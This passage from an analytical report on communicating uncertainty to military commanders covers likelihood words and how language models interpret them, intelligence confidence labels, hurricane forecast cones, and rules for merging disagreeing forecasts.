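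Few military systems will have a long enough record to justify a figure as precise as "63.7%", and steps of five points are usually fine enough. If the estimate is 19% and the threshold is 20%, rounding hides that the estimate is below the threshold, but the system is probably not accurate enough to distinguish the two anyway. It should report that the estimate is too close to the threshold to settle the choice.

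### How language models use the same words

Language models learned words for likelihood from human writing and use them roughly as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven such expressions, ten times each. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and nearly all the models agreed with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

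The models and people differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also disagree among themselves about that word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50. The models put both "likely" and "unlikely" higher than people do, and the average readings of the two words add up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people. A model's "unlikely" therefore tends to stand for a higher probability than the reader assumes, so a commander told that an ambush is "unlikely" could dangerously underestimate the risk.

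Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but no closer to human readings. It also produced some odd failures, such as a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, reversing the scale in at least one trial and giving "impossible" a 90% chance. All 19 models are older than the leading systems of late 2026, so a headquarters would need to repeat the test on whatever system it uses.

A model may also use a word in its ordinary sense but attach it to answers that don't warrant it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected average human ratings of the uncertainty in 115 expressions and used them to score the hedges in models' answers to test questions. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, the answers a model hedged less tended to be right more often. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the hedges were a worse guide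 to correctness than chance. The models also used "possible" when their uncertainty was much lower than the word conveys to people.

The researchers then replaced the values taken from people with new ones for each model, based on how often its hedged answers were correct. The new values were a better guide to the model's errors. This is much like relabelling a miscalibrated number, and a headquarters could do the same by logging how often the things a model calls "likely" turn out to be true.

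Training can change how a model words its uncertainty. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had small models answer each question ten times and measured how often the answers contradicted one another. They added a matching hedge to each answer, such as "likely" when 55–70% of the other answers were compatible with it, and trained the models on the results. On a scale where 1 means the wording matches the model's consistency perfectly and 0.5 means the two are unrelated, the models started at about 0.52. Asking the models to hedge raised the score to at most 0.59, while training raised it to as much as 0.79. In one model, training lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

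This training helps catch answers that a model would change if asked again, but it does not make the answers true. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will be trained to label it certain. If every record available to the model still lists a school as part of a military base, it may well give that wrong answer every time. The trained vocabulary would also have to change for military use, because it uses "likely" for 55–70%, which does not match the NATO or Directive 203 definition.

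### When a model rewrites another source's "likely"

Commanders will often read these words in a language model's summary of reports from several agencies, and the summary can mislead them even if it copies the words exactly. Suppose an allied weather unit puts the chance of bad weather at 15% and, following NATO doctrine, writes "unlikely". An American system repeats the word. An officer who knows Directive 203 takes it to mean 20–45% and cancels the landing, although at 15% it should go ahead.

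Rewording a likelihood adds further error. In the closest available test, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word or phrase that described it, and then separately asked the same model what number that phrase meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original numbers and Claude Opus 4.5's within 6.6, while Claude Haiku 4.5's were off by 15. Four small models were off by 26 to 28 points, worse than the 25 they would have been off by answering "50" every time. A field headquarters might run small models on its own computers when it loses its network connection. Some of the error is unavoidable because one phrase has to cover many numbers, but the stated likelihood could drift far from the original as a report passes through several summaries.

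The content of the report may also affect the translation. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they rated as true. The effect was much larger than in people. A model summarising an analyst's warning could therefore weaken it because the warning conflicts with the rest of the file. Stagg similarly toned down Widewing's forecasts in June 1944, but Tedder had seen the originals and could challenge him.

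The safest rule is for the software to report each probability as the source stated it, whether in numbers or words. If the source gave only a word, the summary should quote it and name the source and its scale, as in "Dutch military intelligence, 0400: 'likely' (NATO term for 60–90%)." The summary should not convert this to "75%", because nobody made that estimate.

### A sentence the commander can use

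"Bad weather is unlikely on Tuesday" leaves the commander to guess what counts as bad, when it matters and how unlikely it is. A better sentence is:

"There is a 25% chance (NATO: unlikely) that the wind on the beaches will exceed Force 4 between 0600 and 1200 on Tuesday."

The statement names an event that somebody can check afterwards and the hours within which it must occur. The number comes first because the commander will compare it with the threshold. The standard word is mainly for allied staffs, who will have to use it in their own reports. Naming the scale prevents confusion between American and NATO terms. A fixed rule should always convert the number into the word, so that a language model never chooses the word freely.

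The sentence leaves out NATO's range of 10–40% because a reader could easily mistake that definition of "unlikely" for the forecaster's uncertainty about Tuesday's wind. The strength of the evidence for the 25% belongs in a separate sentence. The recommendation also needs its own sentence, here to correct the reassuring sound of "unlikely": "This is above the agreed 20% threshold for cancelling."

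The experiments tested official ranges beside words, not this exact form, so a headquarters should try it on its own officers before relying on it. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that used a similar form from 2004 to 2011, putting figures beside its words, for example "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts at first resisted the figures, especially percentages, because they feared readers would take them for scientific measurements. They got used to the figures and began to pay more attention to the judgments behind them.

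## Saying how solid an estimate is

A commander who reads "25% chance of high wind" cannot tell whether the figure rests on thousands of similar days or on almost nothing. Suppose two systems each estimate a 50% chance that an enemy column approaching a bridge will try to cross it. One has a log of 2,000 such columns, of which 1,000 tried to cross. The other has no data and gives 50% because it has no reason to favour either answer. Both then receive reports of five more columns, all of which tried to cross. A common updating rule, (crossings + 1) / (columns + 2), puts the first system's estimate at 50.1% and the second's at 86%.

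If the commander has to decide before any further report arrives, the two estimates should lead to the same decision, since the expected loss depends only on the probability. If there is time to look again, they may lead to different ones. Five more columns in the long log would hardly change its 50%, but an intercepted order to this particular column could raise it to 95%. A single word such as "moderate" cannot express both that an estimate is well founded and that it may soon change.

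### The official labels

Intelligence services still use a single word to say how solid an estimate is. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines analytical confidence as how sound and stable the foundations of a likelihood estimate are. Analysts rate it high, moderate or low based on their information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. Beside the rating, they explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. This explanation is more useful than the rating because a commander can act on it.

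Since 2007, Directive 203 has required US intelligence analysts to state and explain their confidence in their judgments. It did not define the levels of confidence, according to a critique from the National Intelligence University (2024), the US intelligence agencies' own college. Most agencies used the words "low", "moderate" and "high" but applied different criteria. All of them put the most weight on the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts seem to have defaulted to "moderate". In 2013, after senior readers complained, officials ruled that confidence meant the degree of conviction in a judgment, based mainly on trust in the sources. They also told some analysts to state confidence and likelihood in separate sentences. Agencies were still revising their guidance in late 2018, shortly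 before the university's staff wrote the critique.

Intelligence analysts have long confused likelihood with confidence. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, cites a review of 379 declassified American estimates from 1964 to 1994, which found that the writers confused the two. In 2002 the intelligence services judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) point out in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that a reader could take this to mean a 90% chance, or a 60% chance on which most analysts agreed.

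The university's critique considers it nonsensical to say, with low confidence, that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. Yet Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, gave President George W. Bush nearly the same combination in 2007. Analysts were virtually certain that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but they could not find the programme's other parts, so Hayden reported the judgment with low confidence. By Hayden's account, Bush replied that a pre-emptive strike required an imminent threat and was hard to justify with low confidence, and that he would not attack. Israel destroyed the reactor later that year.

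Hayden's combination is coherent if confidence means the amount of evidence about this particular case. A doctor can be nearly certain that an untested patient doesn't have a rare disease, because so few people have it. But if confidence means how little the estimate is likely to change, the combination is close to a contradiction. Possible later estimates, weighted by their probability, must average to the current one, so an estimate of 95% can have at most a 10% chance of falling to 50% or below.

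A vague label is also easy to use against an unwelcome finding. In June 2025 a leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency found, with low confidence, that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stressed the low confidence when he played down the report. But low confidence in the estimate was not evidence for a longer delay, since the damage could also have been lighter than the agency thought. If the agency had instead stated what it had not yet seen and when it expected to see it, that caveat would have been harder to use as a rebuttal.

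### The bin Laden estimates

In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers had to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects their estimates from several accounts of the meetings. The leader of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most estimates were near 80%, but some were 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion".

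Each figure the advisers gave was a likelihood, and the spread between the figures was also a rough sign of how shaky those likelihoods were. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, even called the figures percentages of confidence.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the spread should not have affected Obama's view of the odds. They compare the problem to drawing a marble from one of two urns, without knowing which is which. If 40% of the marbles in one urn are red and 80% in the other, the chance of drawing a red one is 60%. Someone who considers the higher figure twice as credible should say 67%. Averaging estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95% in the same way gives 69%. The lowest estimate came from a "red team" ordered to argue against the evidence, and without it the average is 78%.

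Obama called the odds 50-50. In a radio interview published by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that this gave the most weight to the least credible estimates. *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes that Obama was estimating the odds and stresses that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. Obama's later remark that the probabilities "disguised uncertainty" fits this reading better, since it suggests he was probably not offering an estimate of his own.

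On either reading, Obama needed to know why his advisers disagreed, and he asked. Morell told him that the counterterrorism officials trusted their methods because of recent successes, while Morell had worked on the mistaken Iraq estimates and distrusted circumstantial evidence. They had all seen the same intelligence, so their estimates differed mostly because of their experience, and sharing the files again would not have narrowed the gap.

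### How far the estimate could still move

Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend stating how far new information might shift the estimate within a set time, instead of grading confidence. They describe three situations in which analysts put the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70% but expect to learn different amounts over the next month.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that raiding the compound when bin Laden is absent carries a loss of 65, and not raiding when he is there carries a loss of 35. A raid is then the better choice whenever the chance that he is there exceeds 65%. At 70%, a raid today has an expected loss of 19.5.

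| What analysts expect by the end of the month | Expected loss after waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No new sources; further study leaves the estimate at 60%, 70% or 80%, with equal chances | 17.83 | 1.67 |
| 75% chance of a rise to 80%, 20% of a fall to 50%, 5% of learning that he is not there | 13.25 | 6.25 |
| 35% chance of learning that he is there, 15% that he is not, 50% of no change | 9.75 | 9.75 |

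The likelihood is 70% in all three situations. If waiting a month adds a loss of 5, because bin Laden might notice the surveillance and leave, the president should raid now when no new sources are coming and wait in the other two situations.

The real decision depended on the same point. When officials first told Obama about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked for more intelligence. By spring they had run out of practical ways to collect it, and each further week raised the risk of discovery. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this the only major part of the uncertainty that had changed. The label "low confidence" could have been correct both times, even though it was right to wait in autumn and reasonable to act in spring.

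Their later paper also treats the strength of the evidence as a separate consideration. Evidence strength doesn't change the expected loss, but many people believe that a government should not do serious harm without concrete grounds. Suppose a system estimates a 90% chance that a vehicle is hostile only because nine in ten vehicles on that road at night are. The estimate may be perfectly calibrated, but it isn't based on evidence specific to this vehicle, and a commander who orders a strike may have to explain that afterwards.

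### What national security officials do with the information

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials use these distinctions. In 2016 they presented three invented decisions to 223 people at the US National War College, mostly military officers: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. Each description contained a probability and stated, in random order, whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment. The researchers varied each of these separately and asked the officials to rate several statements from 1 to 7.

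The probability, the amount of disagreement and the prospect of new information each affected support for acting. The effect of reliable evidence narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The answers about whether to gather more information before choosing are the most useful for designing a display:

| | Assessment could change | Assessment unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
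| Analysts disagree | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials were fairly willing to wait whenever the assessment could change, whether or not the analysts disagreed. But when the assessment was unlikely to change, disagreement raised their willingness to wait from 4.31 to 5.01. The researchers call this a sensible two-step rule. Waiting in the second case can be sensible if the delay lets someone question the dissenters, but otherwise the commander is waiting for information that will not come. A system that reports disagreement should also show whether anything could settle it before the deadline.

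The study used short written cases with nothing at stake, so the sizes of the effects would not carry over to a real headquarters, but it shows that officers can use three separate statements about confidence without training. In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated their confidence in the same three ways on five-point scales. They gave all three ratings the same value only 17% of the time, so a single label would usually have lost information.

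### What the display can show instead of a label

An AI advisory system can report the basis of its estimate directly. In the example of the rigged bridge, the display might read:

"70% chance that the column will try to cross before 0500.

Evidence: one drone pass at 2200. Two later reports repeat it.

Testing: 400 logged road movements, none in heavy rain. It is raining now.

Main assumption: the bridge is the only crossing. With a usable ford, the estimate falls to 35%.

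The next information is due from a drone pass at 0130, which has a 60% chance of raising the estimate to 90% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 40%.

The software can produce most of this by rerunning its own estimate. To measure how much the estimate depends on the drone pass, it must remove all three reports from that pass together and recalculate. If it removes only one report at a time, the other two keep the estimate near 70%, making it look much more solid than it is. Counting sources has a similar weakness, and Friedman and Zeckhauser add that one decisive source can be enough for a sound judgment.

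The software can find the main assumption by changing its assumptions one at a time and checking which change moves the estimate furthest or across the commander's threshold. This works only for assumptions that someone has listed. The line about the next drone pass needs a record of past changes, as weather updates do. Without that record, the system should label its figures a guess.

Five lines are too many if the engineers must fire the charges within two minutes. The line about the 0130 drone pass can go, because the pass no longer matters by then. The commander needs the likelihood and whichever weakness could reverse the order, here perhaps "assumes no usable ford". Staff can read the rest beforehand, while there is still time to ask about fords.

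Statements about confidence need testing as much as likelihoods do. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* warns that decision makers must know how to interpret their experts' confidence, because only some experts know how much they know. Testers can check a forecast of how far an estimate will move even if they never learn the outcome. For example, if the brigade blows the bridge, the log will still show whether the 0130 drone pass moved the estimate as predicted. Passing this check doesn't prove accuracy, because a system that ignored all new evidence could correctly predict that its estimates would never move.

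### When the problem itself is unclear

All of this helps the commander decide how much to trust an answer. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that researchers on AI advice concentrate too much on that decision. Researchers usually aim to match people's trust in a system to how trustworthy it is. Benk and Sokol accept this aim for "small-world" problems, where everyone knows the options, the possible states of the world and the consequences. In "large-world" problems, some of these are unknown or unknowable, and the goals may change.

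In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in a trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the tool's answer was justified, but nobody had asked whether the shortest path was what mattered, or whether to turn back or wait.

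Benk and Sokol separate three levels of decision: which option to choose, how to choose, and what the goals and options are. Matching trust to trustworthiness helps someone decide whether to delegate the choice to the software, but it takes the goals and options as given. It also requires a correct answer to judge the software against, which a large-world problem may not have.

A software-ranked list of targets creates the same danger, because officers can debate how reliable the ranking is without asking whether a strike still serves the purpose of the operation. An accurate 70% estimate for the column would not help a brigade commander who has missed an order to withdraw, because holding the bridge is no longer the goal.

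The paper offers an argument but no experiment, and its conclusion is too strong for military use if it leads a headquarters to neglect calibration. The commander still has to decide how far to rely on the checkable estimates within a large problem, such as the column's speed. Benk and Sokol don't claim that trust is irrelevant. They propose instead that people and software work out the uncertainties together, but a commander may not have time for that in the last few minutes. Much of that work has to happen during planning, when staff can ask the software for missing options and conditions that would make the plan pointless. If one of those conditions appears later, the display should show it ahead of the probability.

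### When there is no usable estimate

Friedman and Zeckhauser hold that analysts can always express their beliefs as a number, and that a range with no preferred value amounts to its midpoint. For a choice that cannot wait, "between 0 and 100%" would then mean the same as 50%. But with no evidence, the number depends on how the possibilities are divided. Treating "attack" and "no attack" as equally likely gives an attack 50%, while treating "attack in the north", "attack in the south" and "no attack" as equally likely gives it 67%. A commander with a threshold of 60% would hold back in the first case and act in the second, despite having learned nothing new about the enemy. Friedman and Zeckhauser exclude situations in which nobody can list all the possible answers.

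The system should report "no usable estimate" when equally reasonable framings of the question or starting assumptions put the probability on both sides of the commander's threshold, and the available evidence is not enough to choose between them. If all reasonable framings and assumptions put the probability on the same side, even a rough estimate is usable.

When the system can't produce a usable estimate, its message should include the reason and what would make an estimate possible: "There is no usable estimate of whether the enemy will attack. The answer depends on whether the fuel convoy is real, and no sensor can check that before 0400." The commander then knows that the choice has to be based on something else, such as which mistake would be easier to recover from.

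Software that can decline to give an estimate may do so too often, much as analysts overused the label "moderate". Testers can have it record the estimates it withholds and compare them with whatever outcomes become known. If the withheld estimates are accurate on some kind of question, the system should start reporting its estimates on questions of that kind.

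## Showing a range on maps and charts

A single probability can express a forecast of whether an enemy column will cross a bridge, because there are only two possible outcomes. A forecast of where the column will be at 0300 has to cover many places, some more likely than others. Software usually draws such a forecast as a shaded area on a map or a band on a chart, and the reader has to know what the edge of the shading means.

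The best-studied shape of this kind is the "cone of uncertainty", which the US National Hurricane Center has published since 2002 to show where a storm may go. *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) describes how the public misread it in 2004, when five named storms struck Florida. Researchers have since tested the cone and many alternatives, mostly on students and Florida residents.

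### How forecasters draw the cone

Forecasters predict where the storm's centre will be at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. Around each predicted position they draw a circle just large enough to contain two-thirds of their errors for that lead time over the previous five years. The cone is the area these circles sweep out. The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* gives the radii for 2026, and *Predicting Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Errors using a Probabilistic Neural Network* (2025) gives those for 2013.

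| Hours ahead | Atlantic radius in 2013 (nautical miles) | Atlantic radius in 2026 (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 52 | 39 |
| 48 | 92 | 62 |
| 72 | 128 | 95 |
| 120 | 229 | 200 |

The circles shrink as forecasts improve, but at any of the eight forecast times, the storm's centre should still be outside its circle about a third of the time. James Franklin, who used to lead the National Hurricane Center's hurricane specialists, calls the cone "designed to fail one third of the time" in Scientific American's *How to Decode a Hurricane Forecast*.

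The cone also covers only the storm's centre. Wind, rain and storm surge (seawater that the storm pushes ashore) can reach far outside the cone. And because the circles are based on past forecast errors, every Atlantic storm in a season gets the same ones, whether the models' predicted paths are close together or far apart. One cone looks longer than another only because the storm is moving faster.

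### What Floridians thought it showed

Evans, Broad and colleagues surveyed 2,847 Florida residents online in 2019 for *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty"*. They showed people a cone and asked true-or-false questions about it. Nearly half (48%) thought the cone contained all possible paths of the storm's centre, and the same share thought it meant that no damage was predicted outside it. Only 18% answered all four questions about the cone correctly.

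If everyone had guessed on these true-or-false questions, about half would have seemed to believe that the cone shows every path, and 6% would have got all four right. The respondents did better than that overall, but the survey doesn't show whether their wrong answers came from firm false beliefs or from confusion. Some may also have misread the map's letter codes or answered carelessly, since slightly more respondents were "most worried" about a tropical depression, the weakest category, than about a major hurricane.

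The respondents were younger and better educated than Floridians in general. Education did not help, and on some questions the better-educated respondents did worse.

### Hurricane Ian

In September 2022 Hurricane Ian approached Florida almost parallel to the west coast, so a small change in its angle would move the landfall far north or south. *Building a better hurricane 'cone of uncertainty'* (Henson, 2022) recounts that the models split into two groups between four and two days before landfall. The American and Canadian models sent the storm north towards the Florida Panhandle, while the European and British models turned it east towards the middle of the state's Gulf coast. A cone has one centre line and a fixed width, so it could not show two separate groups of likely paths.

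Hurricane Ian, which killed at least 161 people, came ashore near Fort Myers less than 36 hours after the official forecast track had pointed to Tampa Bay. The cone did reasonably well by its own definition, because Fort Myers was near its right-hand edge. But the surge reached well past that edge and caused major flooding as far south as Naples (Henson, 2026, *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season*).

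Local officials had better information than the cone. By Monday 26 September, forecasts gave many parts of Cape Coral and Fort Myers a 10% to 40% chance of a six-foot surge on Wednesday. That already met Lee County's criteria for a mandatory evacuation, but the county did not order one until Tuesday. Fort Myers was at the edge of the cone, which may have made waiting feel safer. But the county waited even though it had time to act and a forecast that met criteria it had set in advance, so a better map alone might not have been enough.

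### Growing storms and unlucky lines

Experiments can show which feature of a display causes a misreading. Ruginski and colleagues (2016) showed people the same storm forecasts as a cone, a single line or a set of possible tracks, and asked how much damage a given place would suffer. People who saw a cone expected more damage at points the storm would reach later, where the cone is wider, while people who saw the tracks expected less there.

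In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr looked for the reason. They gave students in Utah the storm's present size or wind strength and asked what it would be when the storm reached an oil rig. Nothing in the forecast indicated a change. On a nine-step scale, students who saw a cone predicted that the storm would grow about 0.7 steps more than those who saw tracks did, and that its winds would strengthen about 0.85 steps more. When asked directly, 70% of the cone group and 39% of the track group said the display showed the storm getting larger, so tracks reduced the error but did not remove it.

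Tracks cause a different error, in which people judge a place to be in more danger because a line happens to cross it. In a second experiment, 43 students saw two rigs about 100 km apart and chose the one that would suffer more damage. The rig nearer the middle of the tracks was always in more danger. Students chose it 99.7% of the time when a line ran through it, but only 64% of the time when a line ran through the other rig instead. The lines are only some of the many paths the computer could have drawn, so a rig in a gap between them is no safer than if a line had crossed it.

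Drawing more tracks helps up to a point. In Padilla (2018), *Visual-spatial biases in ensemble cognition*, 200 students saw 9, 17, 33 or 65 tracks and rated the damage at one rig from 1 to 7.

| Tracks shown | Rise in expected damage when a line crossed the rig |
|---|---|
| 9 | 1.7 points |
| 17 | 1.3 points |
| 33 | 1.2 points |
| 65 | 1.6 points |

The effect may have returned at 65 because the lines crowded together. *The Powerful Influence of Marks* reports that explaining the display also reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Padilla describes a similar limit with the cone, where instructions corrected some misconceptions about the map but did not consistently change people's decisions. A briefing on how to read the display is therefore worth giving, but it does not replace fixing the display.

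### Moving tracks and redesigned cones

If lines mislead people, a display could animate the predicted paths instead. In *Dynamic Ensembles versus Cones of Uncertainty*, Witt, Clegg and colleagues showed 18 small squares that flew from the storm to the coast in about 0.15 seconds and left no trail. Forty students decided whether to evacuate a town. The instructions said that the cone held only 67% of the predicted paths, but students who saw it were still much less willing to evacuate towns just outside its edge than towns just inside. With the moving squares, their willingness declined more gradually. A serious drawback was that students evacuated only 72% of the towns near the centre when they saw the squares, compared with 94% when they saw the cone.

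*Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories* (Witt and Clegg, 2021) made a similar comparison and did not find that drawback. Near the centre, students evacuated about 95% of towns with either display. Beyond the cone's edge, they evacuated 39% with the squares and 8% with the cone. These figures come from only eight students, though each made more than 200 decisions. In a further experiment, still lines led to similar evacuation rates, so the benefit seems to come from showing many outcomes rather than from the movement.

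Neither study can establish how many towns the students should have evacuated, because the instructions described both evacuation and storm damage as costly but gave no amounts. If evacuating costs a twentieth of the damage it prevents, 8% may be far too few. If it costs half, even 8% is probably too many. The experiments show that the display changes the decision, but whether the change is an improvement would depend on the commander's threshold for evacuating.

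Blurring the cone's edge seems a simpler solution, but the evidence for it is mixed. In an experiment Padilla cites, blurring the edge of the blue dot that marks a user's position on a phone map made people less inclined to treat that edge as a real division. Millet, Majumdar and colleagues, in *Exploring the Impact of Visualization Design on Non-Expert Interpretation of Hurricane Forecast*, found no benefit from blurring the hurricane cone. They gave 43 students forecasts of nine past storms in three designs: a near-copy of the official cone, one with blurred edges, and one with darker shading where the storm was more likely to go. Students divided 100 points among eight compass directions to show where they thought the storm would head. Neither redesign brought their answers closer to those of three experienced meteorologists.

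The National Hurricane Center is testing a new cone, which it published beside the usual one throughout the 2026 season, taking comments until 30 November. The center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* explains that the new version replaces the circles with ellipses, which treat errors in the storm's speed and direction separately, and is designed to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. Errors in speed are usually larger, so the new cone is mainly longer rather than wider. Henson's 2026 article explains that the center doesn't simply make the old cone much wider because more people would then be inside it year after year, perhaps without much happening to them.

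A headquarters that copies this design should check the 90% figure against past cases. The center bases the ellipse's axes on the 90th percentiles of the two kinds of error. If a designer used exactly those percentiles, and the errors were independent and followed bell curves, both errors would be within their limits 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The ellipse would contain only about 74% of cases, because it also cuts off the corners where both errors are large. The center expects its own ellipses to contain 90%, so it may adjust the axes. Under the same assumptions, a copy without any adjustment would leave out about 26% of cases instead of 10%.

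### The flood crest at Grand Forks

If a forecast leaves out the range, readers may treat its single number as a limit. In 1997 the US National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota. Many people took that as the highest the water would go, and the city's dikes were only a few feet higher. In April the river rose past 54 feet and flooded most of the city. Sellnow and colleagues concluded that "inappropriately unequivocal predictions" had weakened the region's planning (quoted in Eicher, Halperin and colleagues, 2025, *Developing Experimental Probabilistic Intensity Forecast Products for Landfalling Tropical Cyclones*).

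Forecasters could have used their past errors to estimate the risk to the dikes. Suppose those errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 feet (an invented figure). A dike 3 feet above the forecast crest would then have a 23% chance of being too low. Adding another 3 feet would cut that to about 7%. From these figures, a city could see how much building higher would reduce its risk, which it couldn't see from "49 feet" alone.

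There is some evidence that people make better decisions when they are given probabilities. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked participants to decide whether to pay for treating roads against ice. According to Eicher and colleagues, uncertainty information improved the decisions overall and increased trust in the forecast. The format still matters. Padilla describes a 2013 study in which Joslyn and LeClerc showed uncertainty as a bar around a predicted temperature. People read the ends of the bar as the day's high and low, even though a key explained what the ends meant.

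Too many probabilities can also make a display harder to use. Eicher and colleagues showed 1,058 Floridians either the ordinary hurricane cone or one of four versions that gave the chance of landfall and the storm's possible strength for each stretch of coast. People rated their understanding of three of the new versions at 3.6 to 3.7 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.0 for the cone, and the other measures showed few differences. A second study, using revised graphics, found that people understood some parts of the forecast better. Nearly 90% of respondents wanted at least some percentages, but that doesn't show they would use them well. Eicher and colleagues also cite Durbach and Stewart (2011), who found that people made poorer decisions with full probability distributions than with a three-point summary. A low, a middle and a high value are probably enough for most charts in a headquarters.

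### Would trained staff do better?

Few people in these studies resembled a military staff. Only 3% of Padilla's students had experienced a hurricane, and they made dozens of quick judgments for course credit. Staff officers use maps every day, can ask what a symbol means, and may learn how yesterday's forecast turned out. The error *rates* therefore do not apply to a headquarters.

Commanders might make the same errors. Padilla cites research in which experts in psychology, neuroscience and medicine misunderstood error bars, which are standard in scientific papers. Some of the Dutch analysts and cadets whom Dhami and colleagues tested also read the shading of lines the wrong way round. Military training could even make one mistake more likely, though this is a guess that would be easy to test. Officers learn to treat many lines on a map, such as unit boundaries and limits on artillery fire,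 as rules, so they may read the edge of a forecast the same way.

Few studies have directly tested uncertainty displays in command systems. Witt and Clegg cite a study of command decisions by Kirschenbaum and Arruda as evidence that well-presented uncertainty can help, but that study dates from 1994. Witt and Clegg also suggest using moving tracks to hunt submarines, but their own experiments, partly funded by the US Office of Naval Research, tested psychology students on hurricanes.

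### Drawing the range for a commander

Suppose the brigade commander wants to keep the rigged bridge standing until the friendly battalion on the far bank has crossed back, which will take until 0310. Following the hurricane center's method, the software predicts the enemy column's arrival as a band from 0310 to 0530, which holds two-thirds of past errors. A third of arrivals fall outside the band, and if half of those are early, there is a 17% chance that the column reaches the bridge before the battalion has crossed. If the commander has agreed to accept no more than 10%, the plan is too risky. The commander could not tell this from the band alone, because it starts at 0310 and so makes it look as if the battalion has just enough time.

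The display should put the chance of crossing the limit first:

"There is a 17% chance that the column reaches the bridge before our battalion finishes crossing at 0310. The agreed limit is 10%. To meet it, the battalion must be across by about 0245."

The last figure assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. It is the most useful part of the message because the commander can act on it and hurry the battalion by 25 minutes. The band can stay below the message for staff who want to see how the risk changes over time.

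The same approach works on a map. Data journalists quoted in *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) suggested colouring hurricane maps by the chance of hurricane-force winds in each area instead of drawing a cone. A military map could show, beside the field hospital, the chance that enemy guns will be within range of it by 0300. Commanders should be able to see the figure without clicking or hovering.

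Sets of tracks give a general picture of where the column might go, and Padilla's results support showing about 17 to 33 of them. They are a poor way to judge how likely the column is to reach one location, because a line may cross that location by chance. Staff should use the printed probability for that.

If the column could take either of two roads, the map should show both, each with its own probability. A single shaded area around the average position would be centred on the fields between the roads, where the column is least likely to be. A shaded area should also be larger when the present case is unusually uncertain. Henson's 2022 article cites a study of eight hurricane seasons in which cones based on the current spread of the models contained the storm at least as often as the official cone is supposed to. Franklin recalled that the center had often discussed such a cone but worried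 that its size would fluctuate wildly between forecasts. A commander may need to see that the uncertainty has grown, and the display should give the reason, such as "wider since 0100: the two models now predict different roads".

The map or chart needs a separate label for what the range leaves out. A forecast for the column's main body does not cover the scouts ahead of it or the reach of its guns, much as the hurricane cone does not cover storm surge. A forecast based on past road movements also leaves out the possibility that the enemy commander changes the plan. The label could read: "Main body only. Scouts may be 30 minutes ahead. Assumes no change of route."

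Some lines on a military map separate permitted ground from forbidden ground, and the edge of a forecast should never look like one of them. Blurring the edge may help, but Millet and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't enough. It is safer to label the edge with the chance of an outcome beyond it. On the bridge timeline, the label at 0310 would read "1 in 6 arrive earlier than this".

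## Combining forecasts that disagree

Suppose three models forecast the weather for the invented landing, where the commander should cancel if the chance of bad weather exceeds 0.20. They put that chance at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.50. The order then depends on how the system merges them:

| Rule | Result | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Two of three are below 0.20 | Go |
| Median (the middle forecast) | 0.15 | Go |
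| Average of the log-odds | 0.21 | Cancel |
| Average | 0.25 | Cancel |
| Average, with half the weight on the third model | 0.31 | Cancel |

Each of these rules has serious defenders, so an officer who chooses one after seeing the forecasts is in effect choosing the order. Whoever applies the rule should therefore choose it before the forecasts arrive, as with the threshold.

### What each rule assumes

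A majority vote turns each probability into "go" or "cancel" and counts the results, so 0.19 and 0.01 have the same effect. With an odd number of models, it always gives the same decision as the median, because the middle forecast is on the same side of the threshold as the majority.

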